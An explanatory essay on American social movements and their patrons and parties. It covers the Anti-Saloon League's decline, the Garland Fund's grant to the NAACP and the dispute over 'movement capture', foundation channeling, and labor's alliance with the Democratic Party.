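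The Volstead Act exempted prohibition agents from civil service rules, so politicians could give the jobs to their friends. Wheeler used the League's influence to control many of the appointments, which gave congressmen who wanted jobs for supporters another reason to stay on good terms with him. But Dighe describes the Prohibition Bureau under this system as Wheeler's personal empire and says he gave too little attention to whether the agents could do the work. In 1925 the Federal Council of Churches, which represented many of the League's natural supporters, publicly rebuked the League's approach to enforcement. President Coolidge told Congress the same year that enforcement was "far from satisfactory".

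The League's leaders disagreed about strategy. Wheeler wanted to pressure officials as he had pressured legislators, while Ernest Cherrington, who ran the League's publishing, wanted to persuade people to give up alcohol voluntarily. Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification* recounts that Wheeler arranged Cherrington's defeat when the League chose a new national superintendent in 1924. Cherrington's plan would have depended less on the government, but it would have been slow, and nobody can say whether it would have worked.

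### The election of 1928 and the loss of Rockefeller

Wheeler died in 1927. The next year the Democrats nominated Governor Al Smith of New York, a Catholic who openly opposed prohibition. The League's leaders campaigned for the Republican, Herbert Hoover. One of the most prominent, the Methodist bishop James Cannon, was himself a Democrat and organised southern Democrats against Smith. Hoover won easily and carried five former Confederate states.

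The League was following its own rule when it backed the dry candidate against the wet one. The rule had given it leverage because dry votes could go to either party, but that was becoming less true. Smith's party chairman, John Raskob, belonged to the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, a well-funded group that had copied the League's methods. If the Democrats stayed wet, the League would be close to electoral capture, because it could only back the Republicans and they would have little reason to fear it.

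By 1932 the Republicans wanted to stop defending national Prohibition. Their platform promised to enforce the law but also proposed a new amendment that would let each state decide for itself. The Democrats called for outright repeal. The Prohibition Party was free to denounce both parties, and its chairman called Hoover "the most conspicuous turncoat since Benedict Arnold". But it had won less than 0.05% of the vote in 1928, so it had almost no votes to withhold from either.

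The League was also losing its best-known donors. The Rockefellers had given its national, New York and Ohio organisations $305,333 in the four years after ratification, nearly as much as in the previous twenty years. Raymond Fosdick, who became the younger Rockefeller's adviser in 1921, found that their gifts made up almost a quarter of the New York branch's income and advised cutting them to about a tenth. In 1924 a court convicted the branch's head of forgery for falsifying its accounts. Two years later Fosdick told Rockefeller that the League was putting out misleading statements and doctored statistics, and might be doing more harm than good. Rockefeller made his last gifts to the League that year.

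Other rich men still gave to the League. In 1928, when it created a post for Cherrington as head of publicity, education and research, the chain-store owner Sebastian Kresge offered $500,000 for that work. Time's *To Make a Better Country* reported that the money came so quickly that some observers thought the League's leaders had known about it in advance. If they had, a donor's preference may have helped settle an argument that Cherrington had lost four years earlier.

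In June 1932 Rockefeller published a letter calling for repeal, writing that drinking had increased and respect for law had declined. Later research suggests he was wrong about the drinking, but the letter was front-page news, and one dry activist thought it had done more than anything else to make the trend toward repeal overwhelming. Its effect is easy to exaggerate, though, because Rockefeller was among the last prominent businessmen to change sides and had stopped funding the League six years before. The Depression had meanwhile revived the old argument about tax revenue, and the Democrats' platform mentioned the taxes that legal beer would bring in.

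### Lost independence or a limited method

One explanation of the League's failure, and one with a good deal of truth in it, is that the League gave up the independence that had made it powerful. Having chosen many of the government's agents, it could not easily tell the public that they were corrupt or incompetent, and Fosdick's complaint about doctored statistics suggests that it preferred to defend them. Wheeler had asked for the power over appointments; the government had not bought the League with a grant or a seat on a committee. With that power, he took on much of the blame for how the agents behaved.

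The timing suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Smuggling and illegal bars were widespread by the mid-1920s, when the League could still support candidates of either party and won most of its votes in Congress. Wheeler could threaten a congressman with the loss of 500 votes, but he had no similar leverage over people who bought alcohol. The League could still get stricter laws, and as late as 1929 Congress sharply raised the maximum penalties for selling alcohol, but such laws had little effect in cities where the police, the juries and most of the customers disagreed with them.

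The League's method seems to have worked well for a demand that legislators could meet with a single recorded vote, and much less well for one that officials and the public had to meet every day. Staying out of the Prohibition Bureau and the 1928 campaign would have protected the League's reputation, and perhaps some of its influence with Democrats, but it would not have made New York obey the Volstead Act.

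Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, by 63 votes to 23 in the Senate and 289 to 121 in the House. For the first and only time, it sent an amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of state legislatures. The wets wanted to bypass legislatures that gave rural areas more seats than their population justified. Conventions also spared state legislators in both parties a vote on repeal. William Clark, a federal judge who favoured conventions, argued that a lobby would have nothing to threaten delegates with because they would never stand for re-election. Voters chose the delegates on the single question of repeal, so the League's supporters had no influence beyond their own votes. On 5 December 1933, Utah became the 36th state to ratify.

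## The NAACP and the Garland Fund, 1922–1954

Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race. Black and white reformers founded the civil rights organisation in 1909, and for its first twenty years it worked mainly against lynching and mob violence. It turned to schools after 1930, with a grant from a small radical foundation, the American Fund for Public Service, or Garland Fund. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Fund used its money to bring about the NAACP's turn to schools. The legal historian John Fabian Witt replies that the NAACP's leaders helped design the grant and had their own reasons for wanting it.

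### The campaign against lynching

In the early twentieth century, white mobs, mostly in the South, killed Black people every year and rarely faced trial. The NAACP began a national campaign against lynching in 1916. It investigated killings and published its findings, believing that white Americans would demand action once they knew the facts. Presidents Woodrow Wilson and Warren Harding condemned lynching after the NAACP pressed them to. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill by about two votes to one, but the Senate did not pass it.

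The NAACP did better in court. After a massacre of Black people in Arkansas in 1919, courts there sentenced twelve Black men to death in trials dominated by a mob. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that such trials violated the Constitution. The NAACP's board wanted a legal defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000 to bring more cases, but in 1924 the fund held $1,068.

The NAACP relied mainly on its members' contributions. Francis reports that before the Garland Fund, no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had supported it, because wealthy people thought it too radical. The National Urban League, a Black organisation that concentrated on social services, received money from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie. The NAACP could speak freely about any of these foundations, but it could not afford many lawyers.

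### A fund for radicals

In 1920 a Harvard undergraduate named Charles Garland refused an inheritance of about $1 million because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who had just founded the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), persuaded Garland to accept the money and give it away. Baldwin set up the Garland Fund in 1922 with about a dozen directors, including socialists, union leaders, liberal journalists and a few Communists. James Weldon Johnson, a writer and the NAACP's chief executive, was the only Black director.

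Garland told the directors not to use conditions to control the groups they supported. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, totalling $3,365.50, paid for newspaper advertisements supporting the anti-lynching bill. The Fund later helped pay for the defence of Ossian Sweet, a Black doctor in Detroit charged with homicide after his family defended their home against a white mob. It also gave $5,000 to W. E. B. Du Bois, editor of the NAACP's magazine *The Crisis*, to study how southern states divided school money between the races.

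Most of the Fund's money went to labour newspapers, workers' colleges and strikes, and a lot of it achieved nothing. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt 2022) describes a socialist daily that received $55,000 and folded within months, and a series of failed strikes that the Fund had backed. In May 1929 the treasurer, a lawyer named Morris Ernst, complained that the directors rarely voted for a project with much enthusiasm. That month the directors stopped taking applications and decided to fund only projects sponsored by a director or a board committee.

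Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett made up the committee on race. In October 1929 they asked the board to spend most of its remaining money on an NAACP campaign for equal rights. Other directors thought the plan too expensive, too reliant on lawyers and too distant from the labour movement, so the committee scaled it down.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | $3,365.50 granted | Advertisements for the anti-lynching bill |
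| October 1929 | $294,000–314,000 proposed | Equal rights in schools, voting, railroads and juries, with $10,000 for work on lynching |
| 1930 | $100,000 approved | Lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing |
| 1933 | $20,000 requested, $10,000 approved | Lawsuits over schools and interstate transport |

The board approved the $100,000 by six votes to five. The Depression then destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and by Witt's count the NAACP received barely $30,000 for the campaign, about 3% of what the Fund spent in its lifetime.

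Nathan Margold, a young lawyer whom the NAACP hired with the Fund's money, wrote a plan in 1931 that dealt mostly with schools. Charles Hamilton Houston, the former dean of Howard University's law school, took charge in 1934. He decided that $10,000 could not pay for national campaigns on both schools and transport, so he chose schools. The NAACP sued over segregated universities, teachers' pay and unequal school buildings, and it kept suing after the Fund closed in 1941.

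### The argument for capture

*Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations* (Francis, 2015) attributes the NAACP's focus on schools to money. Francis's later article calls this movement capture, meaning a funder's use of its money to redirect a movement's agenda. She adapted the idea from economists' work on regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the agency that is supposed to regulate them. A funder can capture a movement by tying money to a new goal or by raising one of the movement's existing goals above the others. Francis expects this to happen most often when an organisation is young or nearly broke and has few other donors.

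To show that the NAACP's priorities changed, she read the minutes of its monthly board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most often in every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply.

In 1924, Francis writes, Johnson gave the Fund five recommendations on race. The first was more work against lynching, the next was a legal defence fund to win more cases like *Moore*, and the last was a fair share of public school money. At the end of that year Baldwin ranked the Fund's priorities, with labour first, research and education second, and the protection of minorities third. This mismatch did not matter much while the Fund only answered applications. Francis argues that once the directors began designing projects themselves in 1929, their preferences could crowd out the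 NAACP's.

Much of Francis's case rests on letters from early 1930, when Walter White was taking over from Johnson as head of the NAACP. In January, Johnson asked White what the NAACP was doing for Black workers, so that he could reassure the Fund's other directors. White's list began with *Moore*, included a study of lynching and left out schools, which Francis reads as a quiet protest. On 8 March, Ernst told White that his delay in sending cost estimates was hurting the proposal. White complained to Johnson that the Fund already had the figures. Johnson answered that Ernst seemed to want the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours". White then asked Ernst to say exactly what he wanted, promising "I will give you what you want". On 28 March he sent Ernst a draft, saying he had "no pride of authorship".

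Other decisions support the same conclusion. The plan sent to the board that spring was the first without a programme on racial violence. White had included money for *The Crisis*, but the proposal the board saw no longer contained it. The joint committee that oversaw the grant had three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP. In 1933, when the Fund cut the programme again, White objected to losing issues that the NAACP cared about.

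These documents show that White wrote the proposal to Ernst's specifications and resented doing so. They are weaker evidence that White wanted the money to fight lynching and Ernst wanted it for schools, because the passages Francis quotes from the March letters don't mention lynching or schools. The only lawsuits White named were about voting. Voting rights also disappeared from the plan between October and May, so White may have been defending those.

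Francis answers that Black leaders who depended on white patrons could not object openly, so historians who take their polite letters at face value will mistake submission for agreement. That is a fair warning about the archive, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because if White's delay is read as resistance and his cooperation as fear, it is difficult to say how a willing partner's letters would have differed.

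### The argument for strategy

Francis and Witt debated the case in print, each writing twice. Dan Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarises Witt's position as the reverse of capture, in which the NAACP's leaders subtly co-opted the Fund's resources for an agenda they already had.

Witt's fuller version begins with the directors' low opinion of courts. Judges had jailed union leaders, banned strikes and upheld segregation, and several directors distrusted any reform that relied on the state. It would have been odd for them to force a large programme of lawsuits on anyone. Baldwin, who dominated the Fund, opposed the grant, as did the Communists, who preferred to support groups demanding self-determination for the "Black Belt", the mainly Black counties of the South. The anti-communist directors who carried the vote were backing a plan that the NAACP's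 own chief executive had helped to write.

The interest in schools also came partly from the NAACP. Du Bois applied for money to study them in November 1924, four and a half years before the Fund began choosing its own projects. A month later Johnson told the Fund that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry. Most unions in the American Federation of Labor shut out Black workers, and employers could then hire those workers to break strikes. Johnson and Ernst argued that until this changed, any more money given to unions would be wasted.

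Johnson and White argued that Black southerners did not dare to organise and that money alone could not give them the courage, but that winning in court might, by creating "a psychological atmosphere favorable to bold, aggressive action" (passage quoted in Adams, 2025, *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, a review of Witt's book *The Radical Fund*). Witt (2025) adds in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* that Black Americans were about a tenth of the population and had almost no influence in either party, so their leaders deliberately tied their cause to the interests of white workers.

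Witt also defends Margold's report, which Francis calls "infamous". Margold thought suing for equal school funding would mean separate trials in hundreds of districts, whose officials would start cheating again as soon as the lawyers left. He expected officials to find it harder to give white children more if Black and white children attended the same schools. *The Power to Decide* (Weinrib 2025) describes Witt's view that the plan was a way of dealing with the institutions that held power, and that Margold had no naive faith in new legal rights.

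Grant proposals are weak evidence of what the applicants believed. Johnson and White were asking for money from people who cared about labour, so they would have talked about labour whether or not they were sincere. But the NAACP took similar positions elsewhere. In 1924 it urged the American Federation of Labor to organise Black workers, and in 1932 White and Margold began drafting model laws against discrimination by government contractors. White's commitment to Black workers was probably real, but that doesn't show whether he would have put schools ahead of the campaign against lynching if a donor had offered $100,000 for either.

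Witt has since moved away from the claim that the NAACP co-opted the Fund. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he calls the relationship "mutual remaking", in which Black organisations learned about organising from the unions, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism was harming them.

### Telling the two apart

Francis and Witt agree about most of the events. The Fund first supported the NAACP's work against lynching, and its later grant started the schools campaign. Both describe NAACP leaders adapting their requests to the directors' interests, and both think the Depression did much to shrink the programme. They also use the same key evidence, a May 1929 rule that every project needed a sponsor inside the Fund. Francis thinks this let the directors write their grantees' plans, while Witt points out that it favoured any organisation with a friend on the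 board, as the NAACP had in Johnson.

Francis and Witt disagree partly because of how Francis defines capture. Her definition includes raising an existing goal above the others, so it does not help Witt much to show that the NAACP already cared about schools. He needs to show that its leaders would have made schools their main cause anyway, and Francis needs to show that they would have chosen something else.

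Successive drafts of the 1930 proposal would be the best evidence, since they might show who removed the money for anti-lynching work. The NAACP's records include a copy from that spring labelled as having Ernst's corrections. If Ernst cut the money over White's objections, the cut would be hard to describe as the NAACP's strategy. If Johnson dropped it to win a sixth vote, the Fund still influenced the result, but an NAACP leader made the choice.

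It would also help to know how the NAACP spent money that came without conditions. In the 1930s it again asked Congress for an anti-lynching law, as Francis acknowledges, though she thinks the schools campaign took most of its resources. It also helped to pay for the appeal in *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), in which the Supreme Court threw out murder convictions based on confessions that police had obtained by torture. The NAACP evidently still cared about this work, since it kept paying for it itself. But it also went on suing over schools for thirteen years after the Fund closed in 1941. Its leaders may have wanted the campaign all along, or they may have continued because by then they had staff lawyers who specialised in schools and precedents to build on.

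The Fund probably did change the order of the NAACP's priorities. The lynching item disappeared while the NAACP was waiting for a decision on the largest gift anyone had ever offered it, and one would expect an applicant in that position to drop whatever the donor liked least. But Francis's stronger claim, that the NAACP's leaders never really believed in the schools campaign, is hard to reconcile with how long they kept it up.

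White may also have had more leverage than he thought. The Fund's directors had lost faith in most of their other projects and wanted to spend their remaining money. Their committee told them that the NAACP got more for each dollar than any other group in the field, and dismissed the ACLU, which Baldwin ran, as "a spendthrift bunch of wastrels". The NAACP could have refused to lend its name and its lawyers, and the directors would have struggled to replace them. Nothing in the letters suggests that White considered refusing. He had almost no other large donors, and Communist groups were asking the directors for the same money.

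The NAACP won a landmark ruling in *Brown* and gave up some of its work on racial violence, although nobody knows what that work would have achieved with the same money. The victory also harmed some of its members. Black teachers were important in its local branches, and many had supported the early suits for equal pay. Witt cites estimates that desegregation displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers in the 25 years after the ruling.

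### Whether money follows protest

The Garland Fund was an unusual foundation, so its grant to the NAACP cannot show how foundations generally behave. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, used data on foundation grants to Black organisations from the 1950s onwards and found that the money mostly followed protest. Foundations gave little before the sit-ins and marches of the early 1960s and far more afterwards, and they favoured moderate groups with professional staff over the groups that had led the protests.

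Jenkins reached a similar conclusion in a later study with Abigail Halcli of grants between 1953 and 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes their finding that foundation support was "overwhelmingly reactive" to protest, but mentions early exceptions. In 1953, two years before the Montgomery bus boycott, the Field Foundation began supporting the NAACP, and two other foundations began paying for voter education through the Highlander Center, a Tennessee training school for activists.

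The order of events makes it unlikely that foundations created the civil rights movement, but it is weaker evidence of what they wanted from it. Grants would have followed protest whether foundations hoped to quiet the protests or the marches had persuaded their officers that the cause was urgent. Some funders may have preferred moderates because radicals had frightened them, which is known as a radical flank effect.

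The Garland Fund only partly fits this pattern. Its 1922 grant followed six years of campaigning against lynching, but its 1930 grant came before the lawsuits it paid for. This may be why the Fund had so much influence over what those lawsuits were about, since a foundation that arrives late has to choose among existing campaigns.

### How channeling works

Funders can still change a movement a great deal by choosing among existing campaigns. Channeling means steering a movement toward moderate, professional organisations by funding those and not others. Suppose a movement has ten groups that each spend $100,000 a year. Three lobby and bring lawsuits, accounting for 30% of the movement's spending, and the other seven organise protests. If foundations then give those three a total of $1 million, their share rises to $1.3 million out of $2 million, or 65%. Most of the movement's money now goes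 to lobbying and lawsuits, even though no group has changed its aims or received instructions.

The effects can build up from there. The three groups can hire press officers, so reporters call them first, and young activists who need a salary apply to them for jobs. When enthusiasm for protest fades, the other seven may close while the three carry on. A search of all ten groups' archives might find no letters like the ones White and Ernst exchanged, because the foundations never had to change anyone's mind.

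Tax law can have a similar effect. Witt doubts the legal scholar David Pozen's suggestion that changes since 1969 have pushed American foundations towards litigation by giving it clearer tax benefits than other methods. He argues that if a movement needs lawsuits and organising in fixed proportions, cheaper lawsuits leave it with more money for both. But he concedes that a tax advantage may help one side when a movement is already arguing about its methods. His argument also assumes that one organisation controls the whole budget. In a movement of separate organisations, a group that brings lawsuits has no obligation to share its savings with a group that organises marches.

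The best long-run figures come from the environmental movement. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues, 2017) combined records of foundation grants from 1961 to 2000 with a list of environmental groups active in those years to compare funded and unfunded groups. Foundations favoured groups that were older, were based in the north-east, held mainstream ideas or avoided protest. More than half of the money went to the top 20 recipients. The share going to alternative approaches, especially environmental justice, which focuses on pollution in poor and minority communities, had passed 5% by 2000.

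*Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency* sets out the view that foundations serve a ruling class, which uses grants to capture organisations and keep change gradual. Pluralists think that foundations differ enough for many kinds of group to find support. The concentration of grants fits the first view better, but it also has more ordinary explanations. An old organisation has audited accounts and a record that a foundation officer can check, which a new group of volunteers often lacks. Grants would amount to capture only if groups gave up protest to get them, and the pattern of grants cannot show whether that happened or whether foundations picked groups that already avoided protest.

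Some people inside philanthropy think the money went to the wrong places. Sarah Hansen, a former head of the Environmental Grantmakers Association, wrote a report for a group that campaigns to change how foundations give. It says that funders spent $10 billion on the environment and climate between 2000 and 2009, mostly on top-down strategies, and calls for much more support for grassroots groups. According to the Tasmanian Times, the report found that the 2% of environmental groups with budgets above $5 million received more than half of all grants and donations. Hansen argues that this approach fails, since the movement had won no significant policy since the 1980s, but she overlooks the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which set up the trading system that cut acid rain.

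## Organized labor inside the Democratic Party since 1935

The unions that campaigned for President Franklin Roosevelt in 1936 used their own members' money, so no donor could redirect them as the Garland Fund may have redirected the NAACP. Most unions have stayed allied with the Democrats since then. Their alliance is the best evidence for the view that a movement gains more by joining a party than by threatening it from outside.

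### A law before an alliance

The American Federation of Labor (AFL), which mainly represented skilled craftsmen, had long avoided tying itself to a party, instead rewarding friendly politicians and punishing hostile ones. The Democrats were not an obvious ally. Eidlin (2016) notes in *Why Is There No Labor Party in the United States?* that Roosevelt did not mention unions in his 1932 campaign.

In 1933 Congress declared that workers had a right to organise but gave nobody the power to enforce it. Large strikes followed in Toledo, Minneapolis and San Francisco. Senator Robert Wagner, a New York Democrat, proposed a labour board with real powers in 1934, but Roosevelt declined to support him. Wagner tried again the next year, and the Senate passed his bill by 63 votes to 12. Roosevelt endorsed it only at the end and signed it on 5 July 1935.

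The Wagner Act required private employers to bargain with whatever union a majority of their workers chose. It banned company-run unions and created the National Labor Relations Board to hold elections and stop employers from punishing union members. It did not cover farm or domestic workers, many of whom were Black.

*The US industrial workers' movement*, a chapter of Piven and Cloward's *Poor People's Movements*, credits the Wagner Act to unrest in the factories. Roosevelt had tried to keep business on his side but turned to labour after business leaders broke with him and the strikes kept spreading. The dates support this account, because the unions set up their campaign organisation for Roosevelt nine months after he signed the Act. The Populists had likewise got free silver from the Democrats before endorsing Bryan. But the strikers also needed votes in Congress, where the 1934 elections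 had given the Democrats huge majorities.

### What the unions paid and what they got

In 1935 John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, formed what became the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) to recruit all workers in an industry, skilled or not. The following April he founded Labor's Non-Partisan League with Sidney Hillman of the clothing workers and George Berry of the printing pressmen to re-elect Roosevelt.

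Lewis ordered 500,000 miners to give a dollar each, Time's *Labor Partisan League* reported that August. Labor's Non-Partisan League raised more than $1 million, according to Olson's *Labor's Non-Partisan League*, and helped get voters to the polls. Scholars Strategy Network's *The Alliance of U.S. Labor Unions and the Democratic Party* estimates that the League provided about a tenth of the Democrats' campaign money. New York still allowed more than one party to nominate the same candidate, so the League created the American Labor Party there to let socialists vote for Roosevelt without voting Democratic.

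Roosevelt won 523 of the 531 electoral votes. The League claimed to have supplied his margin in Ohio, Illinois and Indiana, but he would have won easily without those states. The unions' money probably mattered more than their votes that year, because Roosevelt had lost much of his support from business.

The unions soon needed help in return. On 30 December 1936 workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside General Motors plants and refused to leave, so the company could not bring in replacements. Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, had won in November with the endorsement of the state's entire labour movement. He sent about 2,000 National Guardsmen but told them not to take sides. When a judge ordered the strikers out, Murphy did not use the Guard to clear the plants. In February General Motors agreed to recognise the union for six months in the 17 plants that had closed.

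Governor Martin Davey of Ohio was a less reliable ally of labor. Early in 1936, with a state election approaching, he refused to send troops against striking rubber workers in Akron, but in 1937, after the election, he used the National Guard to break a strike against several steel companies. Police in Chicago killed ten marchers during the same strike, and Roosevelt responded publicly, "A plague on both your houses."

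Piven and Cloward treat disruption as the source of workers' power, but their evidence suggests that disruption worked best when combined with workers' votes. They conclude that strikers beat their employers only where governors who depended on workers' support were reluctant to send in troops.

Lewis thought that Roosevelt had taken labour's money and given too little back. In October 1940 he endorsed the Republican candidate, Wendell Willkie. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2023), he feared that labour would become a junior partner in the Democratic coalition, with no real power and no way out. The other CIO leaders stayed with Roosevelt, who won re-election, and Lewis resigned as head of the CIO. He could withdraw the miners' money but could not get them to vote for a Republican, so his threat to leave the coalition failed when he carried it out.

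Lewis did more damage with a wartime coal strike in 1943. Congress responded by passing a law, over Roosevelt's veto, that restricted strikes and barred unions from giving to federal campaigns. A Senate committee had recommended such a ban in 1937, but Overacker (1937), in *Campaign Funds in the Presidential Election of 1936*, thought it unlikely because so many members of Congress sympathized with labour. The CIO avoided the ban by setting up a separate political action committee, run by Hillman, which collected voluntary donations.

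### Anchoring groups

In July 1944 Hillman, the head of a fairly small union, had something close to a veto over the Democrats' new vice-presidential candidate, and so had a say in who might become president. The evidence that he blocked James Byrnes, a conservative from South Carolina, is stronger than the evidence that he chose Harry Truman (Schlozman 2015, *When Movements Anchor Parties*).

Schlozman uses the episode to introduce the anchoring group, which commits itself to one party and tries to change what that party stands for. Most lobbies instead work with either party, as the Anti-Saloon League did. An anchoring group supplies votes, or the money, volunteers and networks that produce votes, and the party enacts policies the group wants. Brokers like Hillman, who know both sides well, usually work out the terms.

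A movement's enthusiasts inside a party cannot bring it in without the party's pragmatists, who will agree only if they think the movement offers a better route to a majority than the alternatives. In an interview reprinted in *Daniel Schlozman* (Zeringue, 2015), Schlozman adds that the movement must not upset the rest of the coalition too much.

Labour met these conditions in 1936, when it had money, organisers and members in the big industrial states. The Populists did not, because the Democrats could support silver coinage and appeal directly to Populist voters. The movement against the Vietnam War lacked a lasting organisation. Many of its activists later rose high in the Democratic Party, but Schlozman told Engler and Engler in *How to Take Over a Political Party* that they brought no organised movement with them. The AFL-CIO, formed by a merger in 1955, refused to endorse the antiwar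 Democrat George McGovern for president in 1972. This fits Schlozman's claim that established anchoring groups help to decide who else gets in.

The theory explains past alliances better than it predicts new ones, because it is hard to know what a party's pragmatists will accept until they accept it. It also leaves out movements that win by changing public opinion. Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* cites same-sex marriage, which campaigners won without anchoring a party. Schlozman concedes that he might have given the campaigners the wrong advice.

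He argues that anchoring groups give up a great deal, and his clearest example is the CIO's expulsion of eleven unions in 1949 and 1950 for being dominated by Communists. Unions with leaders close to the Communist Party had included about a quarter of the CIO's members and some of its most dedicated organisers. The alliance with the Democrats was only part of the reason for the expulsions. The Cold War had made Communists unpopular almost everywhere, and a 1947 law denied the labour board's services to unions whose officers would not swear that they were not Communists. But several of the expelled unions had also backed Henry Wallace's third party against Truman in 1948, so the CIO was partly punishing them for trying to leave the Democrats.

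### The record after 1947

Republicans won Congress in 1946 after a wave of strikes, and in 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act. The Act banned several kinds of strike and boycott, and let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts requiring every worker in a workplace to join or pay the union. Truman vetoed it, but Congress overrode him. House Democrats voted 106 to 71 to override their own president. Many of the 106 were southerners, who feared that unions with both Black and white members would threaten segregation.

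The unions have been trying to undo or offset the Act ever since.

| Year | What unions wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Repeal of Taft-Hartley | Republicans and southern Democrats blocked repeal |
| 1965 | An end to state right-to-work laws | Passed the House; a vote to end the Senate filibuster failed by 45 to 47 |
| 1978 | Faster union elections and heavier penalties for illegal firings | Passed the House; supporters reached 58 of the 60 Senate votes they needed |
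| 2009 | Recognition of a union once most workers had signed cards | Never reached a final Senate vote |

The filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by refusing to end debate, explains only part of the record. Scholars Strategy Network attributes the last three failures to it, but Democrats could have ended debate each time if they had voted together. They held 68 Senate seats in 1965 and 61 in 1978, and their caucus had 60 members for several months in 2009 and early 2010. Some Democratic senators refused to end debate, many of them from states with few union members, where unions had little leverage. Taft-Hartley allowed right-to-work laws, which made organising harder in the same states, and so helped preserve the opposition to changing it.

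Union political committees spent about $17.5 million on the 1976 campaign, according to the Federal Election Commission's *1976 Labor Related Political Committees Receipts and Expenditures*. That spending was not enough to pass the reform bill, which failed two years later.

The unions' aims narrowed too. After bills for full employment and national health insurance fell short in the 1940s, unions bargained with employers for their own members' health insurance and pensions. They still supported public programmes, and the AFL-CIO lobbied hard for Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people that Congress created in 1965. But members with good employer insurance had less reason to campaign for other people's coverage.

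### Whether unions would have done better outside

The writer Mike Davis called labor's alliance with the Democrats a "barren marriage" in 1980. Eidlin makes a more detailed case by comparing the United States with Canada. Before the 1930s, independent left-wing parties won similar, mostly small, shares of the vote in both countries. During the Depression, Roosevelt offered workers and farmers some of what they wanted, and support for the independent left-wing parties in the United States collapsed. Canada's two main parties ignored or repressed the same groups, which joined a new party, the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation.

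Some American union leaders also wanted a labour party. Hillman said in 1936 that his union still favoured one in principle, but that Roosevelt's defeat would mean no labour legislation for decades. Eidlin thinks that backing Roosevelt instead tied unions to southern conservatives and reduced them to one interest group among many.

Canadian unions won a good deal from outside the governing party. In 1943 the new party won 34 seats in Ontario's legislature and became the official opposition. Early the next year Canada's Liberal government ordered employers to bargain with unions. The party's successor later pressed the Liberals to adopt public health insurance. About three in ten Canadian workers now belong to unions or work under union contracts, compared with about one in ten in the United States.

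The comparison with Canada is less unfavorable to the American unions than it looks. They got their bargaining law nine years before the Canadians did. A third party with a few dozen seats can also influence a parliament, whereas an American third party has to win whole states to affect a presidential election, and may help the party it most opposes by dividing the vote. Hillman probably chose correctly in 1936, even if the choice served the unions less well later.

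Defenders of the alliance can also point to what happens to unions when Democrats lose elections. In 1959 Wisconsin, under a Democratic governor, became the first state to give public employees bargaining rights, and President Kennedy extended limited rights to federal workers in 1962. About a third of public employees now belong to unions, against 6% of private ones. Wisconsin's Republicans took away most of the state's public-sector bargaining rights in 2011. Michigan's Republicans passed a right-to-work law in 2012, and Democrats repealed it in 2023, soon after winning control of the state government. Unions have good reason to want Democrats in office. It is less clear that they need to promise their support in advance, which depends on whether Republicans would ever compete for it.

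### Electoral capture

In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), the political scientist Paul Frymer studied a group whose votes only one party sought. He calls such a group electorally captured, as distinct from one that stays loyal to a party because the party serves it well. A captured group has no choice because the other party does not want its votes. Its own party's leaders know this and neglect it to pursue swing voters.

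Frymer's main case is Black voters, about nine in ten of whom have backed the Democrats since the 1960s. Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign shows how capture works. Democratic leaders believed that their party was losing white votes because of its association with civil rights. That year they left any mention of redressing racial injustice out of the platform, for the first time in almost three decades, and Clinton publicly criticised the Black rapper Sister Souljah. White voters approved of his remarks by three to one, while Black voters disapproved by nearly as much. Clinton could offend Black voters with little risk because the Republicans were not competing for their support. They could still stay at home, but that was a weaker threat than switching parties.

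Frymer attributes this to two-party competition rather than to particular politicians. He argues that competition can hurt a minority when both parties think that helping it will lose them more votes among the majority than it gains them. Many scholars expect competition to help minorities instead, because the party out of power will look for neglected voters.

The book's chapter on other groups tests the idea on gay and lesbian Democrats and on the Christian Right. Unions only partly fit the idea. Scholars Strategy Network reports that voters in union households have favoured Democrats by margins 9 to 16 points larger than other voters have, but millions of them still vote Republican. Republican presidential candidates have often courted these voters, so union members are not captured in Frymer's sense.

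Unions are closely tied to the Democratic Party. Most Republican leaders want the votes of truck drivers and steelworkers but oppose laws that would make it easier to form a union. The air traffic controllers' union endorsed Ronald Reagan in 1980. When its members went on strike illegally the next year, he fired more than 11,000 of them and banned them from federal jobs. A union leader who threatens to support Republicans can hurt the Democrats but may also hurt the union.

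### Withholding endorsements

In 2023 the United Auto Workers withheld its endorsement of President Joe Biden, complaining that his government was subsidising electric-vehicle factories without requiring good wages. That September Biden became the first sitting president to join a picket line, visiting workers in Michigan during the union's strike against the three big Detroit carmakers. The union endorsed him in January 2024. The delay may have helped persuade him to visit, although he also needed the state's votes, and the workers won their pay rises mainly by striking.

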